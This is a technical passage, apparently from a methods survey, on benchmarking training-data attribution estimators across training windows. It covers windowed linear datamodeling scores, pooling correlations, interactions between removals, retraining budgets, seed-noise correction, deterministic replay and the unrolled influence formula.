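The variant most similar to the ordinary LDS ranks removals of different data from the same window. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues did this separately for each of their four windows and each query. In an earlier version from 2024, Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers on one dataset and then on a second, removed data only from the first, and took their queries from the second. In one case, the first dataset contained handwritten digits at four angles of rotation and the second contained digits at a fifth. They compared SOURCE with influence functions and TRAK, which they applied to both datasets as if they were one, so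 these two methods ignored when the data was used. SOURCE generally did better.

These tests can show which data mattered within a given period, but they cannot compare periods. Multiplying all of an estimator's scores for window 3 by 100 would make it attribute almost everything to window 3, yet every within-window correlation would stay the same. The test by Bae and colleagues also never masks any of the second dataset.

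An evaluator can find out when data mattered by removing the same data from different training windows. Lee and colleagues did this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* with a small linear network that learns the features of eight living things. They removed the dog from the training data for 100 epochs at a time, starting at every 200th epoch, and added up the change in the loss on the cat over each window. Removing the dog hurt most around epoch 3,000, when the dog was helping the network learn about the cat. It helped most around epoch 6,000, because the network was then learning to tell the two apart. Both points matched the extremes of the estimated influence. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier, which fits the order in which the network learns about animals and plants before mammals and birds.

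This is direct evidence about timing, though only in a toy model and without a reported correlation. Measurement also stopped when the removal did, so the experiment doesn't show what lasted until the end of training. A ranking of windows for the dog also doesn't show whether the dog mattered more than another example in any window. Correlations are coarse when there are few windows. With three windows and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order has a one-in-six chance of scoring 1. An evaluator therefore needs many windows or an average over many examples.

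Zhang and colleagues retrain once with a stage skipped, measure the effect on every test point, and correlate these effects with the estimates. The method needs little compute, because a single retraining run gives one comparison per test point. A high correlation means that the estimator can identify the test points that depend most on that stage.

A high correlation across test points within each stage does not mean that the estimator ranks the stages correctly. Suppose skipping stage 1 changes the readout on three test points by 1, 2 and 3, and skipping stage 2 changes it by 10, 20 and 30. An estimator that swaps the two stages predicts 10, 20 and 30 for stage 1 and 1, 2 and 3 for stage 2. Its correlation is perfect for both stages, but it is wrong about which stage mattered more for every test point. A large number of test points can also create false confidence because, as Heidari and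 colleagues note about their own queries, answers from one retrained model are not independent repetitions of the retraining.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues does compare stages. They fine-tuned a language model to detect toxic online comments and divided the run into ten stages. For each stage, they estimated the effect on the model's tendency to respond to mentions of race, gender or religion, which correlate with toxicity in the data. Eight estimates were positive and two were negative. Retraining without the three most positive stages weakened the tendency, and retraining without the two negative stages strengthened it. This supports the signs of the most extreme estimates. Testing the whole ranking would require retraining ten times, leaving out a different stage each time, and then correlating the estimated and measured effects across the ten stages for each test point.

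Deng and colleagues correlate the predicted and actual effects of removing each example in one batch. All of these examples meet the same model at the same learning rate, with the same number of steps left before the readout, so differences in these factors can't distort the comparison. This within-step correlation is useful to a developer choosing which examples to train on at a particular step, but it doesn't show which steps matter. Deng and colleagues also report an overall correlation for removals at different steps. Near the end of a run, the within-step correlation was almost perfect even at learning rates where the overall correlation was low. The overall figure includes early removals, whose effects are much harder to predict.

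Finally, an evaluator can compare the shapes of two curves. In the same toy model, Lee and colleagues removed an example from the whole run, measured the loss on another example throughout training, and correlated this curve with the estimated influence over time. Because this method removes the example from the whole run, the measured curve cannot always separate the effects of early and later uses. If the effect appears in window 1 and then stays level, the early uses may have had a lasting effect, or their effect may have faded while later uses renewed it. An evaluator can distinguish these cases only by removing the example from individual windows.

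Correlations between curves can also overstate the evidence for a match. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve are nearly equal, so a curve over 10,000 epochs contains far fewer than 10,000 independent comparisons. Lee and colleagues also chose their estimator's settings by its correlation with the retrained curves, which makes the close match less surprising. Their mathematical derivation for the same network produced a similar curve, which is better support.

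### Combining windows with different effect sizes

An evaluator with results from several windows can compute a correlation for each window and average them, or pool all the removals into a single correlation. The two can disagree completely when effects are larger in some windows than in others. In this invented case, two estimators, P and Q, predict the effects of three removals in each of two windows:

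| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Average of the two correlations | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effects | 10, 11, 12 | 1, 2, 3 | | |
| Predictions of P | 12, 11, 10 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 | +0.54 |
| Predictions of Q | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 | +1 | −0.54 |

P correctly identifies which window has the larger effects but ranks the data within each window backwards. Q ranks the data within each window perfectly but is wrong about which window has the larger effects. Q is more useful to a developer who wants to filter documents in a particular stage, and P is more useful to an auditor who wants to know which stage to investigate. A benchmark that reported only one of the columns would hide a serious fault in one of the estimators.

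Pooling also gives the windows unequal weight. Suppose two windows have the same number of removals, and in each window half of the removals raise the loss and half lower it. Suppose also that every effect in window 2 is smaller in magnitude than every effect in window 1. The removals from window 2 then fill the middle half of the pooled ranking and account for about an eighth of the variance in the ranks. An estimator that ranks window 1 perfectly but orders the small effects in window 2 at random has a pooled correlation of about 0.88. If it ranks window 2 perfectly and orders the effects in window 1 at random, the pooled correlation is about 0.13. The average of the two windows' separate correlations is 0.5 in both cases.

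Pearson correlation weights the windows even more unevenly. In *MathaMAGICal*, the spread of the effects was 44 times larger in the first window than in the last, so if those two windows were pooled, the first would account for more than 99.9% of the variance. Dividing each window's effects by their spread would equalize the weights, but it would also erase differences in the size of the effects between windows, which are part of what a timing claim describes.

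Effects from different windows should be pooled only if they are comparable. *MathaMAGICal* took each readout at the end of its own window, and the model's loss was far lower by the last window than in the first. A pooled correlation would have mixed changes from very different baselines, so reporting the windows separately, as Lee and colleagues did, was the better choice. A benchmark meant to compare windows should take every readout at the same point, normally the end of training.

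### Errors of size and sign

A plot of measured against predicted effects, with a separate line fitted for each window, shows errors of scale that the LDS ignores. If the predicted sizes are right, every line has a slope of 1. A slope of 0.1 in one window means that the estimator overstates the effects there tenfold, which a correlation within that window would not detect.

Rank correlation can also fail to detect a sign error. If every mask removes the same number of examples from a window, adding a constant to all of the window's scores shifts every prediction by the same amount and does not change the ranking. An estimator could label every document in the window harmful when every one was helpful, and still get a correlation of 1. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues concluded from the positive correlations that a positive score marks a block of text whose removal lowers the loss. The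 correlations show that higher scores go with more harmful blocks, but because each removal took out the same share of the blocks, they cannot show that zero separates helpful blocks from harmful ones. Masks that remove different amounts of data would test this, as would comparing the predicted changes with the original run.

Heidari and colleagues measure size with the normalized mean squared error:

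$$\text{NMSE}=\frac{\sum_j (\hat F_j-F_j)^2}{\sum_j (F_j-\bar F)^2}$$

where $\hat F_j$ is the predicted readout for subset $j$, $F_j$ is the measured one, and $\bar F$ is the mean of the measured readouts. A perfect prediction gives 0, and always predicting the mean gives 1. An estimator that predicted 10, 20 and 30 for true values of 1, 2 and 3 would have a rank correlation of 1 and an NMSE of 567. The measure is too strict for estimators that produce scores only up to an unknown constant, so it is best used alongside the correlation.

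### Removals that interact

The windowed LDS relies on the same additive assumption as the ordinary LDS. Quirke and colleagues state this assumption for the methods in *Bergson*, and Liu and colleagues point out that the score itself relies on it.

This assumption can also fail across windows, because data from one period can stand in for the same data from another. If a document is used in windows 1 and 3, the two uses can be as redundant as two documents that carry the same fact, so removing both can have a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

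The tensor-network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues let the contribution of one group of data depend on which other groups are present, while keeping the number of fitted values manageable. In the main test, small transformers had to chain three additions. The training data had 24 groups of examples, and each of two required additions appeared in three interchangeable groups. A linear datamodel fitted to the results of 512 training runs had an NMSE of 0.687 on new subsets. Doubling the number of runs lowered it only to 0.669, which suggests that the problem was the model's additive form, not a shortage of data. For one of the tensor-network versions, the same doubling cut the NMSE from 0.188 to 0.071. When the researchers removed every group that taught one of the required additions, the typical error in the predicted change, in units of log-probability, was 2.74 for the linear datamodel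 and 1.40 for the tensor network.

In a version with 12 groups, two groups supplied each required addition, so removing any single group from the full set had no effect and the exact leave-one-out scores were all zero. When Heidari and colleagues used those scores to choose four groups to train on, the chosen groups covered everything the task required in only 10% of cases, compared with 5% for random choice. Several datamodels with interactions gave choices that covered everything every time.

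Even exact scores can fail an LDS test. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups, which can be adapted to training windows. Suppose a model needs two facts, X and Y, and succeeds if it has seen each at least once. Each fact appears once early and once late in training, which gives four cells. A cell's score is its Shapley value, the average gain from adding it over all orders of adding the cells. By symmetry, each cell's exact score is 1/4. Of the six masks that keep two cells, four keep one occurrence of each fact, so the model succeeds, and two keep both occurrences of the same fact, so it fails. The scores sum to 1/2 for all six masks, so the predictions are constant and their correlation with the outcomes is undefined.

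Summing group scores also lost much of the accuracy with real retraining. On a task with eight groups, Heidari and colleagues used a fitted datamodel to predict the results for new subsets. Its direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.697 with the retrained results. When they reduced the same datamodel to one Shapley value per group and summed these, the correlation fell to 0.358. For a kernel regression, another method that allows for interactions, it fell from 0.738 to 0.386. A windowed benchmark should therefore accept a direct prediction for each mask from any estimator that can make one, and sum cell scores only for estimators that cannot.

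The removals in these experiments lasted for the whole run, so they do not measure interactions between windows. One of the experiments did track how interactions between groups of data changed during training. Heidari and colleagues trained models on all 256 combinations of eight groups of arithmetic problems and tested them every two epochs. The best additive formula left about 22% of the variation in accuracy unexplained at the end of training, but up to about 66% at earlier points. Some interactions also changed sign: two halves of the hardest group reinforced each other around the time the models were learning to solve such problems, but were largely redundant by the end of training. If this is typical, additive scores are least reliable for readouts taken while a skill is emerging, which is when researchers are most likely to ask about timing.

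Smaller removals usually interact less, but Bae and colleagues found that the LDS of every method they tested dropped sharply when each subset lacked only one example. A practical compromise is to use moderate removals and check a few pairs of cells for interactions, removing each cell alone and then both together, with everything else fixed. If the joint effects are close to the sums of the separate effects, a low windowed LDS probably reflects bad scores. If they are far apart, even an estimator with the correct effect for every single cell would do badly.

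## Budgeting the retraining runs

Retraining takes more compute than any other part of a windowed benchmark. The number of runs depends on the number of windows $W$, the number of masks $M$, the number of seeds $R$ for each mask, and where each run starts and stops.

### Counting the runs

Let one complete training run cost 1, and divide it into $W$ windows of equal length. An evaluator who has a checkpoint from the start of every window can test the windows separately. To test window $w$, the evaluator loads its checkpoint, applies a mask inside the window, and then trains on all the data until the end. This takes $(W-w+1)/W$ of a run, and each window needs it $MR$ times, so the total is

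$$MR\sum_{w=1}^{W}\frac{W-w+1}{W}=MR\,\frac{W+1}{2}$$

With ten windows, 50 masks and two seeds, the retraining takes as much compute as 100 × 5.5 = 550 full runs. The first window accounts for 100 of these and the last for 10. The original runs that supply the checkpoints add one or two more.

If the evaluator instead takes each readout at the end of its window, every continuation lasts $1/W$ of a run. The total is $MR$, or 100 full runs, however many windows there are. The four-window test in *MathaMAGICal* took its readouts this way and used about 1.7 times as many tokens as the run it branched from. This saves a lot of compute, but the evaluator cannot tell from the readouts what lasted until the end of training.

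The third design uses one set of masks that removes data from all the windows at once. Each run goes from start to finish, so the total is again 100, and the readouts come at the end of training.

| Design | Cost in full runs | $W=10$, $M=50$, $R=2$ | Same with $R=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate windows, read at the end of training | $MR(W+1)/2$ | 550 | 275 |
| Separate windows, read at the end of each window | $MR$ | 100 | 50 |
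| Shared masks over all windows | $MR$ | 100 | 50 |

Shared masks save less retraining than they appear to, because each change in the readout combines the effects of ten windows. If the windows contribute equally and independently to the variance, even a perfect prediction for one window has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, with the readout. Correlations over 50 masks have a standard deviation of about 0.14 by chance alone, so for a single query a perfect prediction would be barely distinguishable from chance, and a mediocre one would be indistinguishable from it. Averaging over queries helps only partly, because the queries share the same retrained models.

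An evaluator can recover some precision by fitting the readouts to the predicted effects of all ten windows at once. When testing one window, this removes the variation from the others only if their predictions are good, so a bad prediction for one important window makes the rest harder to test. Shared masks are therefore better for judging an estimator's whole grid of scores than for finding which window it gets wrong.

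Fifty masks is at the low end of published practice. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) used 50 random halves of the training set, while Park and colleagues used 100. Two seeds is well below the five they used, but may be enough if the readout varies little between seeds.

### What seed noise does to a score

For the ordinary LDS, Vary and colleagues write the readout of a single retrained model as

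$$f(S,\xi)=F(S)+\varepsilon(S,\xi)$$

Here $S$ is the training subset that the mask keeps, $\xi$ is the randomness of the run, and $F(S)$ is the expected readout over that randomness. The noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero for every subset. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of $F$ across subsets and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the noise. Averaging $R$ independent seeds gives readouts with variance $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. Their covariance with the predictions stays the same, because the noise is unrelated to the predictions. The correlation therefore has the same numerator as before and a larger denominator:

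$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}$$

Extra masks do not remove this bias. With infinitely many masks the score would still settle at $\rho_R$, not at the true correlation $\rho$.

Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for three common test cases. ResNet-9 is a small image classifier, and in QNLI a language model, here BERT, decides whether a sentence answers a question. The last four columns give the factor by which noise multiplies the correlation.

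| Test case | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With the usual five seeds, noise would limit even a perfect estimator to a score of about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues noticed this effect in 2023, when their scores were lower with one model per subset than with five. The noise also distorts comparisons between datasets. With five seeds, a score of 0.50 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.65, while 0.60 on QNLI corresponds to 0.61. The image classifiers started from random parameters and the language models from pretrained ones, which probably explains part of the difference in noise.

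### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

The obvious remedy is to train with more seeds, but that leaves fewer masks for the same money. Vary and colleagues estimate the size of the noise and subtract its contribution:

1. Train at least two models on each subset, with different seeds. For each subset, compute the mean of the readouts and their sample variance.
2. Average these variances over the subsets to get $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
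3. Compute the variance of the subset means. It contains the signal plus leftover noise, so subtract $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ to get $\hat\sigma_F^2$.
4. Compute the covariance between the predictions and the subset means, and divide it by $\hat\sigma_F$ and by the standard deviation of the predictions.
5. Clip the result to lie between −1 and 1. If the estimated variance of the signal or of the predictions is not positive, return 0.

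An invented case with four subsets and two seeds shows the arithmetic:

| Subset | Prediction | Readout, seed 1 | Readout, seed 2 | Mean | Variance between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The means have a variance of 3.33, the predictions have a variance of 1.67, and their covariance is 1.67. The ordinary Pearson correlation is $1.67/\sqrt{1.67\times3.33}=0.71$. Averaging two seeds halves the noise variance from 2 to 1, so the signal variance is $3.33-1=2.33$. The corrected correlation is $1.67/\sqrt{1.67\times2.33}=0.85$.

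Vary and colleagues prove bounds on the typical error for a total of $N=MR$ runs. With plain averaging and the best choice of $R$, the bound shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many runs. The correction improves the rate to $N^{-1/2}$, which reduces the multiple to four. For a fixed $N$, the bound with the correction is smallest when $R$ is about $\lambda$. This suggests using two seeds, the fewest allowed, for the two language tasks and three or four for CIFAR-10, although a bound is only a rough guide.

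They tested the correction on models retrained with held-out seeds. On CIFAR-10, two seeds with the correction left much less bias than averaging 20 seeds without it. They also used two seeds to reconstruct the score that five would have given, which is useful for comparisons with older results, by applying the attenuation formula to the corrected correlation with $R=5$. For the same accuracy, the reconstruction needed 2 to 5 times fewer retraining runs than averaging five seeds. Using two seeds instead of five accounts for a factor of 2.5 if the number of subsets stays the same.

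The formulas apply to Pearson correlation, while the LDS uses Spearman. If the predictions and the expected readouts are jointly Gaussian across random subsets, the two are related by

$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right)$$

which turns the 0.85 in the example into 0.83. A Gaussian shape is plausible when each prediction is a sum over thousands of examples. In 220 combinations of dataset, estimator and numbers of seeds and models, the average discrepancy from the Gaussian expectation stayed below 0.006. The assumption is not exactly true, however. On WikiText-2 the readouts departed further from a Gaussian shape as the researchers averaged more seeds. The conversion itself changes the score by only about 0.02 at most in these tests, so small departures do little harm.

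### When there are few masks

A Spearman correlation from a small number of masks is biased even without any noise. Each mask's rank comes from comparing it with the other $M-1$ masks. When the calculation multiplies a mask's two ranks, most of the terms involve two different comparison masks, but some use the same one for both ranks. Those terms measure Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that the estimator puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The expected value of the sample correlation is therefore a mixture:

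$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho]=\frac{(M-2)\rho+3\tau}{M+1}$$

Since $\tau$ is usually closer to zero than $\rho$, the score comes out too low. For a true correlation of 0.5 and Gaussian data, the bias is about −0.01 with 50 masks, −0.04 with ten and −0.08 with five. Vary and colleagues remove it with a classical estimator from 1948:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{(M+1)\hat\rho-3\hat\tau}{M-2}$$

The first worked LDS example, with five subsets, had $\hat\rho=0.8$. Eight of its ten pairs were in the right order, so $\hat\tau=0.6$ and the corrected value is $(4.8-1.8)/3=1$. A value of 1 would mean a perfect estimator, although this one got two pairs wrong. The correction is right on average, but with five masks and one query the random error is far larger than the bias.

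The correction is more useful when there are many queries, because averaging over them reduces the random error but not the bias. On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 queries, 32 subsets with the correction gave the same accuracy as 96 without it. Four subsets came within 3.2% of the score from all 300. But each subset in this experiment was averaged over 40 seeds, so the four subsets represent 160 training runs. The correction is unlikely to save a similar share of runs in a window test with eight queries, like the one in *MathaMAGICal*.

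### The cost of the attributions

Scores from an attribution method also contain noise, for instance from the choice of model that the method analyses. Researchers often reduce it by averaging scores over several models. If $c$ is the ratio of noise to signal in the scores, Vary and colleagues predict the LDS of a group of $E$ models from a smaller group of $K$:

$$\rho_E\approx\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}$$

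They estimate $c$ from how much individual models' predictions differ. With $c=2$, a score of 0.30 from two models would rise to about 0.39 with ten. In most of their tests, the scores they predicted using two models were within 0.008 of the measured scores. TRAK with one model per set of scores was noisier on CIFAR-10 and needed five models.

This reduces the number of attribution runs but not retraining runs, and attribution can take up much of the budget. Adding a query barely increases the compute needed for retraining, but MAGIC needs a separate calculation for each query, which Ilyas and Engstrom estimate takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Fifty queries would therefore take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs, more than the less compute-intensive designs in the first table.

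### Sharing the retrained models

The same retrained models can test any estimator, so evaluators can store them, or just their readouts, for reuse. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) released trained checkpoints with *dattri*, a software library for attribution, because some metrics require hundreds or thousands of retraining runs. Another library, quanda, distributes 100 subset models for each of its LDS benchmarks. Its documentation page, *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*, recommends computing the readouts once and training new subset models in parallel, one per job.

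The retraining banks that Vary and colleagues released are much larger:

| Bank | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Training runs | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300 | 40 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| QNLI, BERT | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 481 |

Readouts take up little space. The GPT-2 bank contains fewer than four million of them, about 15 megabytes, while the 8,000 models behind them would fill about 4 terabytes. But if only the readouts are stored, nobody can add a query later.

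Each run in these banks leaves out a random half of the data from start to finish, so the banks can't test claims about timing. A windowed benchmark would need its own bank. The case for sharing that bank is even stronger, given the 550 runs in the example, although developers could also tune their methods to a public bank.

### What carries over to windows

For the average-run target, the attenuation formula and the noise correction apply unchanged to each window's correlation. The values of $\lambda$ for whole-run removal can't be reused, because removing data from only one window has a smaller effect.

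Suppose the examples' effects add up and are about the same size in every window. The variance of the readout across masks is then proportional to $n\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $n$ is the number of examples that the masks can remove and $\alpha$ is the fraction they keep. Removing a random half of one window out of ten therefore gives a tenth of the variance of removing a random half of the whole dataset. If the seed noise stayed the same, $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10 would rise from 3.43 to about 34, and the correlation measured with two seeds would be only 0.23 of its true value.

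The correction would not fully fix this. To keep the division stable, Vary and colleagues kept the estimated signal variance in their experiments at or above a quarter of the observed variance. The correction can therefore at most double a correlation, and it is incomplete whenever $\lambda/R$ is above 3. With $\lambda=34$, the evaluator would need at least 12 seeds per mask to stay below that limit.

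Seed noise is a much bigger problem when each run removes only a little data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a language model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across seeds. It was almost as large when only the initial parameters or only the data order varied. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues used masks that each removed 1% of the blocks in a window. The standard deviation of the resulting changes in loss ranged from 0.00027 in the first window to 0.000006 in the last. The comparison is crude because the models and test data differ, but it implies a $\lambda$ of nearly 1,000 even for the first window. Raising the attenuation factor to 0.9 by averaging independent seeds would then take about 4,000 runs per mask.

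Restarting from a shared checkpoint removes some of this noise. Using the same seeds for every mask removes more, because a seed that raises the loss equally for all masks does not affect their ranking. Vary and colleagues used shared seeds for GPT-2, following the procedure in *Bergson*. They subtracted each seed's average readout before estimating the noise, leaving only the part that differs between masks. The 0.39 for WikiText-2 is therefore not strictly comparable with the other two values, which come from independent seeds. Their error bounds also assume independent observations, which shared seeds do not provide. For windows, the reduction in noise probably outweighs these drawbacks.

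The evaluator also has to decide what a seed changes. Continuations from the same checkpoint with different data orders share a history, so averaging over them covers only the randomness after the checkpoint. Averaging over whole runs requires a separate original run for each seed. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which compares continuations from stored checkpoints, uses a statistical model with separate terms for the run, the checkpoint and the repetition. The evaluator could fit a similar model to a windowed benchmark's results to find out where the noise comes from.

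The correction for few masks does not involve the seeds, so it works for both the average-run and the fixed-run target. It assumes that the evaluator draws the masks independently and that there are no ties. The masks are not quite independent if the design forces every group to appear equally often in each window, and time-blind scores often produce ties.

The Gaussian conversion is doubtful when the masks remove a few large groups, since the predictions can then take only a few values. Reporting the corrected Pearson correlation is safer in that case. The saving of 2 to 5 times comes from random halves of whole datasets and may be quite different for windows.

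### Replaying one run

For the fixed-run target, the evaluator sets $R=1$, because variation between seeds should not be treated as noise and averaged out. This halves the budgets in the first table. The evaluator also should not average attribution scores over models from other runs, because those models have different histories.

In exchange, the evaluator must reproduce the run exactly. Any replay error acts like seed noise in the attenuation formula, where $\lambda$ is now the variance of the replay error divided by the variance of the true effects. In the last window of *MathaMAGICal*, the effects were about six times the rounding error of the loss calculation, so $\lambda$ was about 0.03, which hardly affects the correlation.

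Retraining runs can differ even with the same seed. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), which tests an optimizer for language models, repeated several training runs with the same nominal seed and settings, and the results differed by up to 0.0029. That difference was small enough for comparing optimizers, but it is about ten times the standard deviation of the effects in Lee and colleagues' first window.

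Such differences can come from rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of addition, which can vary on a graphics processor. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice, and different chips produce different random numbers from the same seed.

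Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility across different hardware. A framework's deterministic settings are usually enough for determinism. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), identical results are not generally guaranteed across types of graphics processor or versions of the software. To get them, Donaghy and colleagues wrote their own mathematical operations and fixed the order of every sum. Training their 1.6-billion-parameter model this way was about five times slower on the full cluster than with optimized standard software.

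A benchmark does not need that overhead if all its runs use the same type of machine and the same software. The bank should then be complete before the hardware changes. Anyone who later adds masks on different machines should first repeat the unmasked run on those machines and measure the new effects against that run.

An Adam checkpoint stores the parameters and both running averages, which take about 12 bytes per parameter in 32-bit numbers. The 152-million-parameter model in *MathaMAGICal* would need 1.8 gigabytes per checkpoint, so storing ten is easy. If no checkpoint falls at the start of a window, the evaluator can replay the run from the last checkpoint before it. *OPEN-1B* includes a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

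Data order takes more care, because with ordinary data loaders, changing the number of processors can change which examples share a batch. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by defining a single sequence of training text before dividing it among the processors. To resume the sequence, they store the number of documents already used from each source, the epoch counts, the state of the random number generator and any text left over from filling the last block. Removing data must not disturb the sequence either, so the trainer Quirke and colleagues built for *Bergson* keeps the removed text in its batch but gives it a loss weight of zero.

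Before measuring anything, the evaluator should check that replay works. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* describes a strict check that runs the same unmodified continuation twice from an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, and requires every bit of the parameters, the optimizer state and the raw outputs to match. It also warns of an easy-to-miss bug in which a restored model can share memory with the stored checkpoint, so that training one branch overwrites the starting point of the next. The code for those experiments therefore checks that each branch has its own copy.

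Starting a run can also take longer than the training itself. When Lee and colleagues resumed their main run for its last 3%, preparation took 2.35 hours, mostly to rebuild the dataset, and training took 0.7 hours. If every mask in a short window required a new start, preparation would take most of the time. Loading the data once and running many masks in the same job would avoid most of this repeated work.

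Exact replay makes the ground truth well defined, but not necessarily predictable. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single parameter by the smallest possible amount at the start of training. The finished models varied about as much as models trained with different seeds. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that this sensitivity is strongest at the beginning and falls rapidly as training continues. Removing an example from an early window may therefore change the model a great deal for reasons largely unrelated to the example's content. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps before the attributed period is enough to make the outcome respond smoothly to changes in the data, but their method then cannot attribute anything to those steps.

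Early windows also take the most compute to test at the end of training, so a control that takes little compute is worthwhile. The evaluator can change one parameter by the smallest possible amount at the start of the window, remove no data, and train to the end. If the readout changes about as much as it does when data are removed, the window is poorly suited to testing any estimator against this run.

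## The estimators under test and their accuracy at single steps

Most estimators that follow training step by step use the same formula to approximate TSLOO, the effect of dropping one example from one step. Hara and colleagues derived this formula for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Later methods differ mainly in how they compute it and which optimizer they assume. Zhang and colleagues' AA-Score, for instance, adds momentum and scores whole stages of training. Bayesian influence functions instead measure how the losses on two examples vary together near a checkpoint.

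### Carrying a dropped gradient forward

Suppose the evaluator drops example $z$ from step $s$. To turn this into a smooth change, multiply the example's gradient at that step by $1-\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon=0$ gives the original run and $\varepsilon=1$ drops the example. The derivative of the parameters with respect to $\varepsilon$ just after the step is

$$\frac{d\theta_{s+1}}{d\varepsilon}=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)$$

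The later batches stay the same, but their gradients change because the parameters have shifted. The Hessian $\mathbf{H}_k$ of the batch loss converts a small shift in the parameters into a shift in the gradient, so each later step multiplies the difference by a matrix:

$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\varepsilon}=(\mathbf{I}-\eta_k\mathbf{H}_k)\frac{d\theta_k}{d\varepsilon}$$

Repeating this until the end of training and multiplying by the query's gradient gives the unrolled-influence formula:

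$$\text{TSLOO}^{(s)}(z;z_q)\approx\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_T,z_q)^{\top}\Big[(\mathbf{I}-\eta_{T-1}\mathbf{H}_{T-1})\cdots(\mathbf{I}-\eta_{s+1}\mathbf{H}_{s+1})\Big]\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)$$

The step number affects the learning rate, the model used to compute the gradient, and the number of factors in the brackets, so two copies of a document at different steps get different scores. If training uses an example in several epochs, the estimator sums one such term for each use.

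In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, each later step multiplies an early difference by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h$ is 0.01, 37% of the difference remains after 100 steps, and if it is 0.0001, 99% remains. Differences therefore fade quickly in directions of high curvature and persist in nearly flat ones. Where the loss curves downward, $h$ is negative and later steps amplify the difference.

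In the one-parameter model used earlier to compare interventions, the curvature was always 1 and the learning rate was 0.5. Example A had a gradient of −8 at step 1, so dropping it from a batch of two changes the parameter by $0.25\times(-8)=-2$. Each of the three later steps halves this change, leaving −0.25, which is exactly what retraining gave.

The formula was exact there only because the curvature never changed. Suppose instead that every later step trains on the loss $\theta^4/4$, which has gradient $\theta^3$ and curvature $3\theta^2$. The parameter is 1 after step 1, and the dropped example had a gradient of −2, with no division by the batch size. At a learning rate of 0.1, dropping it puts the parameter at 0.8. The formula multiplies the difference of −0.2 by $1-0.1\times3=0.7$, using the curvature at 1. But the curvature at 0.8 is only 1.92, so the changed run shrinks less than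 the formula assumes, and more of the difference survives:

| Learning rate | | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | True difference | −0.200 | −0.151 | −0.120 |
| 0.1 | Formula | −0.200 | −0.140 | −0.106 |
| 0.1 | Shortfall | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| 0.2 | True difference | −0.400 | −0.243 | −0.175 |
| 0.2 | Formula | −0.400 | −0.160 | −0.099 |
| 0.2 | Shortfall | 0% | 34% | 44% |

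Doubling the learning rate makes the error more than three times as large, and every further step adds to it.

Theory gives only loose limits on this error. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, Hara and colleagues proved a bound that shrinks as more steps follow. Their bound for non-convex losses, the kind neural networks have, grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues proved a bound that does not depend on the length of the run. They assumed that the learning rate and the curvature both fall during training and that longer runs use smaller learning rates. Under these assumptions, the learning rates add up to about the same total in a run of any length. People usually train for longer to let the model learn more, so the bound offers little reassurance about real runs.

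### Data value embedding

Hara and colleagues evaluate the formula backwards from the end of training. They start with the query's gradient there and multiply it by each earlier step's factor in turn, which scores all training examples for that query in a single pass. They never build the Hessian because they need only its products with vectors, each of which takes only a little more computation than a gradient. But the pass needs the parameters from every step. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model to which exact unrolling had been applied by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

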